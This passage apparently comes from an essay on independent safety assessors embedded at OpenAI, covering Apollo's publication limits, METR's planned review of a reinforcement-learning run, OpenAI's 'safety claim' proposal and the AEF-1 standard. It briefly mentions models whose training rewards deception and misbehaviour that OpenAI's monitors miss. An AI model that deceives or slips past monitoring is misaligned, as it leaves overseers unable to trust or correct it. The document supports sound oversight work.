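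Apollo Research can talk to OpenAI's staff, but it can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Requiring confirmation is a reasonable safeguard against rumours, but here the confirmation comes from the company being audited. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

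METR's planned work at OpenAI comes closest to auditing a reinforcement learning run. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far by sampling checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records. It would choose its own priorities within the agreed access and could run its own experiments. Repeating the run would be extremely expensive, but METR could test the saved checkpoints and look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed.

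### What must an auditor test?

Financial auditors work to published accounting and auditing standards, but OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's own proposal, which starts from the "safety claim", a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. Each claim should specify the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A safety case combines such claims to argue that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity.

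Under this proposal, assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the safety case's conditions, and whether training rewarded deception. They would also test the safeguards by attacking them. The proposal therefore includes new tests as well as a review of records, which answers part of Power's objection to audits that examine only paperwork. But OpenAI wrote the list for an examination of itself, and it wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

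The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has a standard for evaluators' working conditions called AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). It requires, among other things, that evaluators publish a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot, which will help readers judge how free the assessors were. But good working conditions don't determine which tests an assessor should run or how many times to run them.

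Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests would be especially useful for Illinois's annual audits, because a better result on new tests may mean only that the new tests were easier. An auditor could repeat some of last year's tests and add new ones that the company hasn't had a year to prepare for.
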